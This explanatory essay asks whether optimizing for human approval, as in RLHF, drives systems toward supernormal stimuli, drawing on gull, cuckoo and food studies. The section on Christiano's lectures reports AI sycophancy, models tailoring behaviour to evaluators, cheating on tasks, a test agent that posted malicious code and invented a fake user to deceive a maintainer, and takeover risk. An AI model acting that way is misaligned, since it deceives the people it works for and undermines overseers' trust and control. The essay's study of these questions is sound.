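# Whether optimizing for human approval finds supernormal stimuli

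## The question and the argument behind it

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural thing an animal evolved or learned to respond to. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen coined the term in his work on instinct in the mid-twentieth century, and some of his best-known cases involve eggs. Certain small songbirds lay pale blue eggs dappled with grey. Tinbergen and his students gave them a bright blue dummy egg with black polka dots, so large that the birds kept sliding off it. The birds still chose to sit on the dummy, which would never hatch, instead of on their own eggs.

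Chatbots may offer a human parallel. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan for a café and gets two replies to choose from. One admires the plan and suggests a name. The other points out that her budget leaves out business tax and that the money will run out by spring. She may well prefer the admiring reply, though the other would have helped her more. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for agreement or flattery beyond what the facts warrant. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) counts it among the products of training that optimizes imperfect measures such as user approval and engagement.

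Tinbergen knew what he wanted to test when he made his dummy egg, but a chatbot can flatter people without anyone at an AI company writing the flattery. An automatic procedure may have increased the flattery because people reacted well to it. The question is therefore whether, and under what conditions, a search process that keeps whatever people react to most tends to arrive at supernormal stimuli.

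This report uses five terms to compare birds, slot machines and chatbots. The receiver is the animal or person whose reaction counts. The optimizer is any process that keeps what scores higher, such as natural selection, a design team, a ranking algorithm or a training run. Approval is a favourable judgement that a person gives, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Engagement is behaviour that companies count as a sign of interest, such as clicks, hours spent, return visits or money staked. Benefit is what the person gains by standards they would accept on reflection, and it may not show in approval or engagement. The café owner, for example, would show approval by pressing thumbs-up and engagement by coming back the next evening to talk about curtains. Her benefit would be that the café is still open in the summer.

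Chatbot developers literally optimize for approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two or more answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that people should choose A about 88% of the time. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This lets the reward model stand in for human judges on far more text than they could read. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who teaches the graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, treats RLHF as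 a problem of social aggregation, because the score combines the choices of many people who disagree. The procedure doesn't check what happens after someone acts on an answer, such as whether the café stayed open.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting trouble from such a process runs as follows.

1. Human reactions include responses that exaggerated cues can push past their natural level.
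2. The optimizer can produce such cues, and its search finds them.
3. At the top of the score, reaction and benefit part.
4. The people reacting do not correct for it in time.

Therefore the optimizer ends at supernormal stimuli.

If people have responses that cues can overdrive, and the search is good enough to find those cues, the optimizer already reaches a supernormal stimulus, because the definition requires only a response above the natural level, not harm. A smoke alarm, for example, wakes a sleeper far better than the smell of smoke does, and people are glad of it. The other two premises explain why a stimulus would be bad and why it would last: people's reactions diverge from what benefits them, and people fail to correct this. Someone who accepts the premises about psychology and search can still reject the worry by denying either of these.

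Each premise can also fail on its own. Many responses rise and then fall as a stimulus gets stronger, as when people enjoy a warm bath but not a scalding one. Praise might work the same way, pleasing people up to a point and then sounding false, in which case an optimizer for approval would settle on moderate praise. The search may also fail to reach exaggerated stimuli. A feed that ranks existing posts can show only those posts, while a chatbot can produce almost any text, so the chatbot has much more room to exaggerate.

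Reaction and benefit can diverge in a weaker or a stronger sense, and people easily confuse the two. In the weaker sense, the top-scoring option does less good than another option the optimizer could have offered. The café owner who gets the admiring reply is an example: she misses the warning about tax, but she may be no worse off than if she had asked nobody. In the stronger sense, the top-scoring option leaves the person worse off than if they had received nothing. Evidence for the weaker version is much easier to find, and it does not establish the stronger one.

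Correction can come from people, who learn to distrust a product, cancel it or buy from a rival, and sometimes from legislatures. The important factor is how quickly it happens compared with the optimizer's changes. A species that falls for a decoy needs generations to evolve a defence, a person may need a few bad weeks to learn, and a software company can ship a new version within days.

### Three readings of "reliably"

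Does optimizing for human reactions reliably find supernormal stimuli? "Reliably" can stand for at least three claims, and evidence that settles one may not bear on the others.

The universal reading, on which every optimizer that scores human reactions ends at supernormal stimuli, is false if there is even one counterexample. A spelling checker would be one if its developers tuned it on how often writers accept its corrections. Writers accept a correction mostly because it is right, and exaggerating a correct spelling can't make it more correct.

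The more modest, conditional reading is that the optimizer ends at supernormal stimuli in most cases that meet certain conditions. The premises suggest that the conditions might be that the cue can vary beyond its natural range, the score arrives before the consequences, and leaving is hard or slow. Most of the useful work on the question is stating such conditions in advance and then counting cases, including those where nothing went wrong. If someone picks the conditions after seeing which products did harm, the claim will always come out true and won't predict anything.

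The limit reading is that an optimizer finds supernormal stimuli whenever optimization is strong enough. Weak search stays close to ordinary things, where a measure may track benefit well enough, but strong search reaches extremes where the measure may stop tracking it. This reading matters most for AI, because the search keeps getting stronger. It is also the easiest to protect from evidence, since a defender can explain away any harmless product by calling its optimizer too weak. Testing it requires a measure of optimization strength that does not depend on the outcome, such as the number of candidate answers a system compares before it keeps one. If the limit reading is right, the score should keep rising as that number grows, while benefit levels off and eventually drops.

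The limit reading could be true even if every product now on sale is harmless, and the conditional reading could be true even of a weak optimizer, such as a confectioner trying out recipes.

### From candy bars to training runs

The idea entered the discussion of AI through the confectioner. In March 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a short blog post about markets, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*. He began with the deaths of at least three people who had played online games for days without rest, and asked how a product could become so absorbing that after 57 hours a customer would choose another hour of it over food or sleep.

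Yudkowsky's main example is a candy bar, which holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers ate. In their world, tasty food was also nourishing, so a taste for such things served them well. Confectioners then learned to supply the taste without the nourishment. They faced no comparable pressure to make the bar healthy, because buyers can't taste whether food is healthy. Yudkowsky described the result as "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset". This description treats the human palate as a learned predictor that fails on unfamiliar inputs, and the idea extends easily to a reward model that fails in the same way.

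For Yudkowsky, the optimizer is competition. He did not expect game makers to stop short of ruining their players, even though a player without a job cannot pay a subscription. A company that makes its game 5% more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers, so each company has a reason to go a little further than the last, well past the point where customers start to suffer. He was also pessimistic about correction, arguing that willpower evolved against ancestral temptations and that resisting anything uses up a limited supply of mental energy. Large attempts to replicate the experiments behind the mental energy claim have mostly failed, but his argument requires only that resisting takes some effort and that some people will not manage it.

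The post contains little evidence. Three deaths among millions of players show that an extreme outcome is possible, but Yudkowsky himself called such cases the exception. The figures of 5% and half the customers are illustrations, not measurements.

The better objections came from readers' comments under the post, and nearly all of them concern correction. One reader avoided *World of Warcraft* altogether, suspecting they would become addicted, and pointed out that if enough vulnerable people did the same, the most addictive games would lose sales. Another expected games to become safer because companies can't sell to customers who have died. A reply distinguished the industry's interest from a single company's: if a game that kills 10% of its players each year holds the market, a rival that is more fun and kills 15% still makes its owner rich. A third reader argued that people who know their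 weakness can choose a workplace without a candy machine, and that in economists' models such measures are good enough unless people systematically underestimate how weak they are. Someone asked in response whether the number of addictions that make people miserable isn't good evidence that they do. The fourth premise depends mainly on whether people underestimate their weakness, an empirical question that nobody in the thread had the data to settle.

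The candy bar example then spread into AI safety writing. *Superstimuli*, by brook, Multicore and Ruby, quotes Yudkowsky's passage and refers readers to Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target) and to wireheading, the direct stimulation of a reward signal. It appears on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. Unlike the zoologists, it reserves the word for modern inventions that satisfy a desire better than anything in the ancestral environment could and that also damage survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. Anyone who adopts this usage and shows that people respond to a product more strongly than to anything natural must still show that the product does harm, and may not notice that this evidence is missing.

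Paul Christiano, one of the people who built RLHF, gave a related warning in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI risk, held in Toronto on November 9–11. He developed the method as an early researcher at OpenAI, according to the organizers' programme, the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. In his opening lecture, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was a "high risk" that within three years AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and no one would be able to stop them. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible.

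According to *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026), Christiano and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, see RLHF as a temporary fix because it gives a system an incentive to score well and does not teach it to help. In a report from the last evening, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) writes that Christiano also said systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

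On the other side, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported findings in December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These findings are compatible with Christiano's position. In the summary introducing his interview with Christiano, *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that better graders and fixes for gamed rewards will help up to the next few generations of models, but that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. This warning is about a limit, since fixes that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones.

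It is less clear how much of the argument applies to supernormal stimuli. A system can earn a high score from a person by deceiving them about the facts, or by giving them something they react to more strongly than it deserves. Christiano's example in Toronto was of deception. During a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then invented a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was an obstacle to the agent, and the episode didn't depend on an exaggerated human response. The example supports a premise common to both cases, that a high score need not mean a benefit to the person. It has no bearing on whether praise, sweetness or company can push a human response past its natural level, as the polka-dotted egg did for the songbirds.

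## What makes a stimulus supernormal

The argument's first premise is that exaggerated cues can push some of a receiver's responses past their natural level. The clearest tests come from animals, because a researcher can show a gull or a butterfly the natural stimulus and an altered copy, and count its responses to each. The tests support the premise, but less uniformly than popular accounts suggest.

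### Gull chicks and the striped rod

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and the parent brings up food. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, changing one feature at a time, and counted the pecks. A long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, though it hardly resembled a gull.

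Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical tests, but *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) reports them for a closely related species on an island in the Bristol Channel. Ross-Smith hatched the eggs in an incubator, so the chicks had never seen a parent, and gave each chick 30 seconds with each object. In one experiment, 31 chicks pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times and a flat card model of an adult's head 17.1 times. In another, with 22 chicks, the averages were 20.9 for the rod and 10.4 for the head. In a third, also with 22 chicks, they were 22.0 and 20.1, a difference that chance could easily explain.

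The third result probably depended on the other objects in the series. Four of them combined three of the rod's four features (length, thinness, red colour and stripes), and Ross-Smith suspects that seeing so many attractive objects made the chicks peck more at everything, including the plain head. If so, the size of a supernormal effect depends partly on what else the animal has just seen.

Her second experiment also separated the rod's features by adding them to the model head one at a time. White stripes added 6.7 pecks, a red bill 3.5, extra length 0.6 and thinness 0.1. These add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5. When she varied the rod's width from 1 to 12 millimetres, pecking was highest at 3 to 4.5 millimetres and lower for both thinner and thicker rods.

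Most of the rod's effect came from its stripes, which is odd because no adult in this group of gulls has white stripes on its bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod resembled the bill as a crouching chick first sees it, from below, with the red patch drawn out into a thin line. Ross-Smith built a model of that view, and chicks pecked at it no more than at a model of the side view. She leans towards the explanation that the rod looks like food, since young chicks eat worms, which are thin, reddish and ringed. She could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. The food explanation would complicate the most famous example in the field, because the natural stimulus would then be a worm, and nobody has shown that chicks peck at the rod more than at a worm.

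Not every gull responds to every exaggeration. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman included an extremely long, thin bill among his models because of Tinbergen and Perdeck's result, but it did no better than the standard bill.

### What happened to the red patch

Tinbergen's other well-known experiment with gull chicks tested the colour of the patch. Textbooks cite it as proof that chicks hatch with a preference for red. Machteld, a biologist who blogs about the episode, recalls that Tinbergen left some of his models and data sheets behind when he moved from Leiden University to Oxford. Her doctoral supervisor, Carel ten Cate, compared the sheets with what Tinbergen later published.

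In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later reasoned that they had grown tired of the red-patched model because he had shown it more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures to allow for this. In later accounts, he described an experiment he had never carried out, in which he showed all the models equally often. The story changed over ten publications, according to the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009). In a news story reposted on *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, ten Cate said that many small changes had added up to a large one.

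ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran both experiments with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red patch more often than the rest, as Tinbergen really had, red was again not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first, and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen had guessed right about the birds and had misdescribed his evidence.

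The replication has little bearing on supernormal stimuli in general, though it is sometimes taken as support for them. Red is the natural colour of the patch, so the chicks preferred the normal stimulus. The episode is more useful as a warning about method, because anyone who took the first data at face value could have called the black patch supernormal, when the chicks preferred it only because they had seen too much red.

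### Eggs and butterflies

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, spent much of the 1950s and 1960s finding out which eggs gulls prefer. He made about two hundred dummy eggs and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. In each choice test, he placed two dummies on the rim of a nest and watched which one the bird chose. According to *Baerends' eggs*, a short account from the University of Groningen, size and shape mattered most, and the gulls cared little about colour or dots. They ignored flat eggs and disliked square ones, but tried hard to retrieve large eggs with rounded corners.

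The detailed results that Baerends published with Rudolf Drent in 1982 are more complicated. Ghirlanda and Enquist report in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999) that the gulls consistently chose the lighter of two grey eggs but did not reliably choose pure white over darker shades. At least one colour also worked better than the natural one. Colour probably has a real effect, but a small one compared with size.

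A change of colour can also trigger a competing response. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, describes gulls that sat equally well on blue, yellow, black and white eggs but threw red objects out of the nest. Given a bright red egg of normal size and shape, a gull would start to sit, peck at the egg, then start to sit again. If it managed to settle, it came to rest because it could feel the egg and no longer reacted to the colour.

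Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles. In 1937 Koehler and Zagarus offered them white dummy eggs with black speckles, which had the same pattern but higher contrast, and the birds preferred these to normal eggs. Koehler and Zagarus did not test other degrees of contrast, however, so their work does not show how far the preference extends, and Ghirlanda and Enquist treat the case as provisional.

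Male grayling butterflies take off after passing females, and in work published in 1942 Tinbergen's group counted these pursuit flights while moving dummy females past them. The darker the dummy, the more often males chased it. They also chased a fluttering dummy more than a gliding one, and a near one more than a distant one. These effects added up. Painting a white, gliding dummy dark increased the response as much as making it flutter. Tinbergen compared the response to the level of a reservoir fed by several streams, which depends only on their total flow. The gains from the rod's features add up in the same way, so a strong enough cue can make up for missing ones. This may be why an object with no head, eye or feathers can draw a stronger response than a model that has all three.

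### Peak shift

Gulls and graylings show these preferences without training, but animals can also acquire them. In 1959 the psychologist Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food when a light had a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. Some of the birds also learned that a second light, of a slightly longer wavelength, meant no food. When Hanson tested the pigeons on a range of colours, these birds pecked most at a wavelength that had never brought them food. It was shorter than 550 nanometres, and so further from the unrewarded light. Psychologists call this peak shift. The closer the two training wavelengths were, the further the peak moved. Pigeons trained only on the 550-nanometre light showed no shift.

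The same thing seems to happen outside the laboratory. Young zebra finches learn what the sexes look like from their parents, and a male later prefers females whose beak colour is even less like his father's than his mother's was.

Peak shift can be slight. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, trained bumblebees to find sugar water in artificial flowers of one colour and plain water in another, then offered them six colours from green to blue. The bees visited the colour just beyond the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded colour, but no more often. Bees given an extra drop of sugar water before the test showed even less of a shift, so the response depends on the receiver's state as well as the stimulus. The new colour would not be supernormal if the bees' response only leaned towards it without the peak moving. *Endless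 forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) calls this an area shift, a weaker effect than peak shift.

Researchers used to treat peak shift and supernormality as separate subjects, because psychologists studied learned responses and zoologists studied inborn ones. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed the evidence from both fields on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. They found no difference in principle between the two effects. How the stimulus varied mattered more.

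Some changes, such as making a sound louder, alter how strongly a stimulus acts on the senses. The response often keeps rising along these intensity dimensions, and some unfamiliar stimuli get a considerably stronger response than the familiar one. Other changes, such as changing a light's colour but not its brightness, rearrange a constant amount of stimulation. The response along these rearrangement dimensions peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger there than at the familiar stimulus itself.

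### Why loudness and colour behave differently

A small piece of arithmetic from Ghirlanda and Enquist's 1999 paper reproduces both patterns. They describe each stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor in a sense organ, from 0 for no activity to 1 for the maximum. To find the overlap between two stimuli, one multiplies their activations receptor by receptor and adds up the results. Suppose an animal responds to a stimulus s⁺ and has learned or evolved not to respond to s⁻. Its response to any new stimulus s then depends on

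d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

where the dot stands for overlap. The higher d is, the stronger the response.

Suppose an animal has two receptors, one for a tone and one for a constant background, such as the light in its cage. The unrewarded tone gives s⁻ = (0.4, 0.2), and a louder, rewarded tone gives s⁺ = (0.6, 0.2). A tone's score is its overlap with the rewarded tone minus its overlap with the unrewarded tone. For the rewarded tone, these overlaps are 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 and 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28, so it scores 0.12. A still louder tone that the animal has never heard gives (0.8, 0.2). Its overlaps are 0.52 and 0.36, so it scores 0.16. Each further increase of 0.2 in the tone receptor's response adds 0.04 to the score, until the receptor reaches its maximum.

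This result is hard to explain with the common-sense idea that animals respond to a new stimulus according to how similar it is to a familiar one. Nothing is more similar to the rewarded tone than the tone itself, so any change should weaken the response. *Intensity generalisation* (Ghirlanda, 2002) argues more generally that similarity-based accounts are hard to reconcile with how animals respond to changes in intensity. Unlike similarity, overlap can increase when the stimulus changes. The rewarded tone overlaps more with the louder tone (0.52) than with itself (0.40).

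The response grows in the direction away from the unrewarded stimulus, which isn't always the direction of greater strength. Researchers trained two groups of rats on noises of 78 and 87 decibels, rewarding the louder noise in one group and the quieter in the other. In both groups the response rose from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, so one group responded more to quieter noise. Graylings likewise prefer darker females, which reflect less light. The plover eggs fit too, if the unrewarded stimulus is the plain ground around the nest. An egg has both lighter and darker parts than the ground, and a dummy with whiter whites and blacker speckles differs from the ground even more in both directions.

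A simple model of colour vision has five receptors in a row, each tuned to a slightly different wavelength. A light activates one receptor fully and its neighbours by half. Changing the wavelength moves this pattern along the row without making it stronger.

| Light | Activation of the five receptors | d(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded, s⁻ | (0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | −0.50 |
| Rewarded, s⁺ | (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
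| One step further from s⁻ | (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| Two steps further from s⁻ | (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The first step beyond the rewarded light reduces overlap with the rewarded light by 0.50 and overlap with the unrewarded one by 0.75, so the score rises. The second step reduces overlap with the rewarded light by another 0.75 but overlap with the unrewarded one by only the remaining 0.25, so the score falls. The response therefore peaks one step past the familiar light, which is a small-scale version of Hanson's result. If the two training lights were too far apart to overlap, moving away would not raise the score, and the peak would stay at the rewarded light. The same is true if the animal has learned only to tell a tone from silence, because silence overlaps equally with every pitch.

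The model's inventors acknowledge its limits. It ranks stimuli but doesn't predict how many pecks each will get, and it assumes that the animal has no strong bias of its own. It also fails for tilted lines. Animals respond to these much as they respond to colours, but lines at different angles overlap on the retina only near their centres. Ghirlanda and Enquist think such cases would require modelling what the brain does with signals from the eye. Real intensity curves also sometimes bend, as with the gulls that did not reliably choose pure white eggs. Biologists call a preference open-ended if the response doesn't decline within the range they tested, but it could still decline beyond that range.

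This limits the first premise. Supernormal stimuli exist along a rearrangement dimension, but they are close to normal and only slightly more effective. A stimulus exaggerated far beyond anything in nature can be more effective only along a dimension that behaves like intensity, as sweetness and loudness plausibly do. Nobody can list the receptors for praise, so the model can't show whether flattery works more like loudness or colour. Experiments that give people praise in graded doses would have to settle that.

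### Novelty, preference and addiction

People often call a product supernormal when they mean that it is new, popular or hard to give up.

Novelty can strengthen a response whichever way a cue is changed, whereas a supernormal effect depends on the direction of the change. Ross-Smith altered the red patch on real gull heads so that it reflected more or less ultraviolet light than usual. Chicks pecked more at both altered heads than at the normal one, which suggests that they were reacting to novelty. The effect was gone on a second day of testing. She used only three heads, so the result could be due to other differences between them, but her design can help separate the two explanations by changing the cue in both directions and repeating the test after the novelty has had time to wear off.

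A preference is evidence that a stimulus is supernormal only if the animal responds more strongly to it than to the natural stimulus. Picking the larger of two apples doesn't qualify, because both apples are natural. *Supernormal Stimuli*, Barrett's article introducing her 2010 book of the same name, opens with a fighting fish that batters itself against its own reflection and a hen that keeps laying although the farmer takes every egg. Neither case involves a supernormal stimulus, although both animals waste their effort. The reflection is no stronger a cue than a real rival would be, and the hen isn't responding to an exaggerated cue.

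Addiction is a change in the receiver that develops with repeated use. Addicted people need more of the thing, crave it when it is absent, and continue despite the harm, and they can come to want it more than they enjoy it. A supernormal response doesn't require repeated use, since an incubator-hatched chick pecks at the striped rod within a day or two of hatching. Addiction also doesn't require a supernormal stimulus. Many people become addicted to cigarettes, though few enjoy their first one more than anything in nature.

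### From birds to people

Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard Medical School, did more than anyone to apply Tinbergen's idea to people. Like Yudkowsky, she sees a mismatch between old instincts and manufactured temptations. Her examples are sugary drinks, French fries, stuffed animals with huge eyes, television, video games, pornography, and speeches about menacing enemies, which she links to the violence of the last century's wars. Her article reports no experiments on these examples, and other evidence supports some of them much better than others.

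War is the weakest case. To test it, someone would have to define the natural level of response to a threatening neighbour and show that a speech provokes a stronger one. A speech about an enemy may also be accurate, and then a strong reaction is not a mistake. Television and pornography are somewhat better candidates because they have identifiable natural counterparts, company and sex. But high consumption doesn't show a stronger response. People may watch television for hours because it takes little money or effort and is always available, while friends are busy. A fair comparison would offer both at the same moment, for the same money and effort.

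Large-eyed toys are a better-supported example. Faces can be altered a little at a time, much like Tinbergen's model bills, and Ross-Smith cites work by Costa and Corazza (2006) as evidence that people prefer some physical features in exaggerated form. That work is about what people like to look at, and it doesn't show that anyone neglects a baby for a toy, as songbirds neglected their own eggs for Tinbergen's dummy.

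Food is the best-tested case, because researchers can control what people are offered and weigh what they leave. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a hospital research unit for four weeks. The participants spent two weeks on ultra-processed meals, which manufacturers make largely from refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks on minimally processed ones, in random order. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and let people eat as much or as little as they liked. Participants ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, whereas they lost 0.9 kilograms on the minimally processed diet.

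Much like the gull experiments, this trial compared two versions of a stimulus and found a clear difference in the measured response. Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so ratings alone would not have revealed the effect. The trial does not establish which cue was responsible. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in them had more calories per gram because the researchers had matched the fibre partly by adding it to drinks. The comparison diet of fresh, cooked food is also only a stand-in for whatever human appetite evolved to handle.

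Later work suggests that processing itself is not the cue. In interim results from a follow-up trial, which Hall made public in late 2024, people overate most on ultra-processed meals that were dense in calories and rich in combinations such as fat with sugar or salt. Most of the excess disappeared when ultra-processed meals were low in both. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health* (Samuel Dicken and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 55 adults in England had food delivered to their homes and spent eight weeks on each diet. This time both diets followed the official advice on healthy eating. People lost weight on both, about 2% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and about 1% on the ultra-processed one.

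## Whether a search rewarded by reactions finds supernormal stimuli

The people who designed the dummy eggs, the striped rod and the ultra-processed meals had some idea of what they were exaggerating. The argument's second premise is that an optimizer needs no such idea, and its fourth is that receivers do not correct for the result in time. Evidence on both comes from optimizers that have no theory of their target, the oldest of which is natural selection.

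### Cuckoo chicks

A common cuckoo lays a single egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick throws out the other eggs and chicks, so its foster parents feed only it. Their reaction to the chick determines how much it eats, so selection has favored traits in cuckoo chicks that make hosts bring more food.

Reed warblers feed one cuckoo chick at about the same rate as four chicks of their own. In 1998 Davies, Kilner and Noble found that the cuckoo chick's size alone did not explain this. When they replaced a warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a young cuckoo, the warblers fed it at roughly the rate for one warbler chick.

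The hosts fed the cuckoo more because of its calls. A lone warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole brood about 3.6 times, but a single cuckoo calls 5.6 times. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick, the hosts fed the chick as much as they would have fed a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect. Both recordings also increased feeding at ordinary warbler nests, but the calls of one warbler chick did not.

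Whether the cuckoo chick counts as a supernormal stimulus depends on whether it is compared with one warbler chick or a whole brood. It gets far more food than any single warbler chick could, but only about as much as a brood, even though it calls 50% faster than a brood. Davies and his colleagues think the extra calling makes up for a weaker visual cue, since the parents see one open mouth instead of four. Cues add up in a similar way for gulls and graylings. Selection did find an exaggerated cue, but the cuckoo doesn't make its hosts work harder than their own young can.

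Some cuckoos imitate the calls of their hosts' chicks without exaggerating them. Chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, usually grow up in fairy-wren nests and sound like fairy-wren chicks. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, a review of vocal learning, describes an experiment in which researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos to thornbill nests. As the cuckoos grew, their calls changed in length and pitch range until they closely resembled those of thornbill chicks. If the hosts' feeding guides this change, it is a search within a single lifetime that ends at a good imitation of the natural stimulus.

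### When hosts resist

A pair that raises a cuckoo loses its own brood, so selection acts on hosts as well. Holen, Sætre and colleagues analysed this contest with game theory in *Parasites and supernormal manipulation* (2001). In their model, parasites vary in how strongly they signal, and hosts vary in which signals they accept. A stable state exists only if hosts accept every signal and the best signal strength for parasites is below a threshold, which depends on how common parasitism is. If parasites signal more strongly than that, hosts that reject strong signals spread, because they can recognize a parasite by its exaggerated signal. Supernormal signals can therefore last only where parasitism is rare enough.

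To see why, suppose a host deserts any nest where the calling exceeds a certain rate. In this invented example, the rule catches every cuckoo but also misfires at 2% of the other nests, where the host's own brood is unusually hungry. If one nest in 100 holds a cuckoo, hosts that follow the rule desert one cuckoo and about two of their own broods. As long as escaping a cuckoo is worth no more than a brood, hosts that ignore the rule do better. If 20 nests in 100 hold a cuckoo, the rule makes hosts desert 20 cuckoos and fewer than two of their own broods, so those that follow it do better. Exaggerating further doesn't help the cuckoo, because hosts could then raise the threshold and desert fewer of their own broods.

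Field experiments with eggs fit the general pattern. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* describes how researchers put model cuckoo eggs into reed warbler nests in several populations, including two in Wales that had no cuckoos. Populations that suffered less parasitism tolerated the eggs more readily. Birds probably move between these populations too often for each to have evolved its own defences, so individual warblers may become more suspicious when cuckoos are about. But the experiments tested only responses to eggs, and many reed warblers still raise the cuckoos that hatch.

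The fourth premise depends partly on whether receivers adapt faster than the optimizer changes. In Holen's model, it also depends on how much receivers lose by distrusting honest cues. An animal or person who meets one exaggerated cue among a thousand honest ones may do best to trust them all, even if they could quickly learn not to.

### Cuckoo calls played to swallows

If the cuckoo's call exploits something parent birds have in common, it should also work on species whose nests cuckoos rarely use. Some evidence suggests it does, as red-winged blackbirds, an American species, bring more food when they hear it. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, expected the same of barn swallows in a nature reserve in northeastern China. Cuckoos there had laid in 62 of 373 nests of their usual host, the Oriental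 reed warbler, while an earlier survey of 349 swallow nests had found no cuckoos.

The team fixed a speaker within 30 centimetres of each swallow nest and filmed the parents for an hour at a time. The speaker either stayed silent or played the calls of swallow chicks, of cuckoo chicks reared by warblers, or of the one cuckoo chick the team had recorded in a swallow nest. About 90 nests received the first three treatments, and 45 also received the last. Male swallows made fewer feeding visits during both cuckoo recordings than during silence or swallow calls. Females made fewer visits only during the calls of warbler-reared cuckoos.

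The cuckoo recordings were also quieter, at about 62 and 59 decibels at 2.5 metres, against 66 for the swallow chicks. Loudness is a matter of intensity, so the quieter calls would be expected to do worse. But loudness can't be the whole explanation, because the cuckoo calls also did worse than silence. A more serious problem is that the swallow chicks' own calls did not reliably increase feeding either. The set-up may therefore have been unable to detect a supernormal effect, and the parents may just have disliked a strange noise beside the nest. Even so, Tian and colleagues have a reasonable case that a call shaped by the reactions of one host can put off another. A search rewarded by reactions finds what works on the receivers that gave those reactions, and it may not work on others.

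### Evolving a picture

Neuroscientists have built a search that works on the same principle as the evolution of the cuckoo's call, but is much faster and can be rerun. It uses pictures in place of calls and a neuron's activity in place of food as the reward. The method is called XDream. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested it on artificial neurons in image-recognition networks, where they could compare its results with more than a million photographs.

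XDream has three parts. An image generator, itself a neural network, turns a long list of numbers (a code) into a picture. The target neuron supplies a score for each picture, a single number measuring how active the picture makes it. A genetic algorithm keeps the codes of high-scoring pictures, combines and randomly alters them, and passes the new codes to the generator. Apart from the scores, the algorithm has no information about how the neuron is wired or what it responds to.

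One run targeted a unit that had learned to detect goldfish. It started from 20 random codes, which produced noise-like patterns, and ran for 500 rounds of 20 pictures, or 10,000 in all. The unit's activity climbed quickly and levelled off after about 300 rounds. The best picture in the last round scored 72.42, compared with 30.67 for the best of 10,000 randomly drawn photographs and 40.55 for the best of all 1.4 million photographs in the collection, a picture of a goldfish.

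This meets the definition of a supernormal stimulus, because the unit learned its response from photographs but responded nearly 80% more strongly to something that was not a photograph. Undirected search achieved little, since looking at about 140 times as many photographs raised the best score by only ten points.

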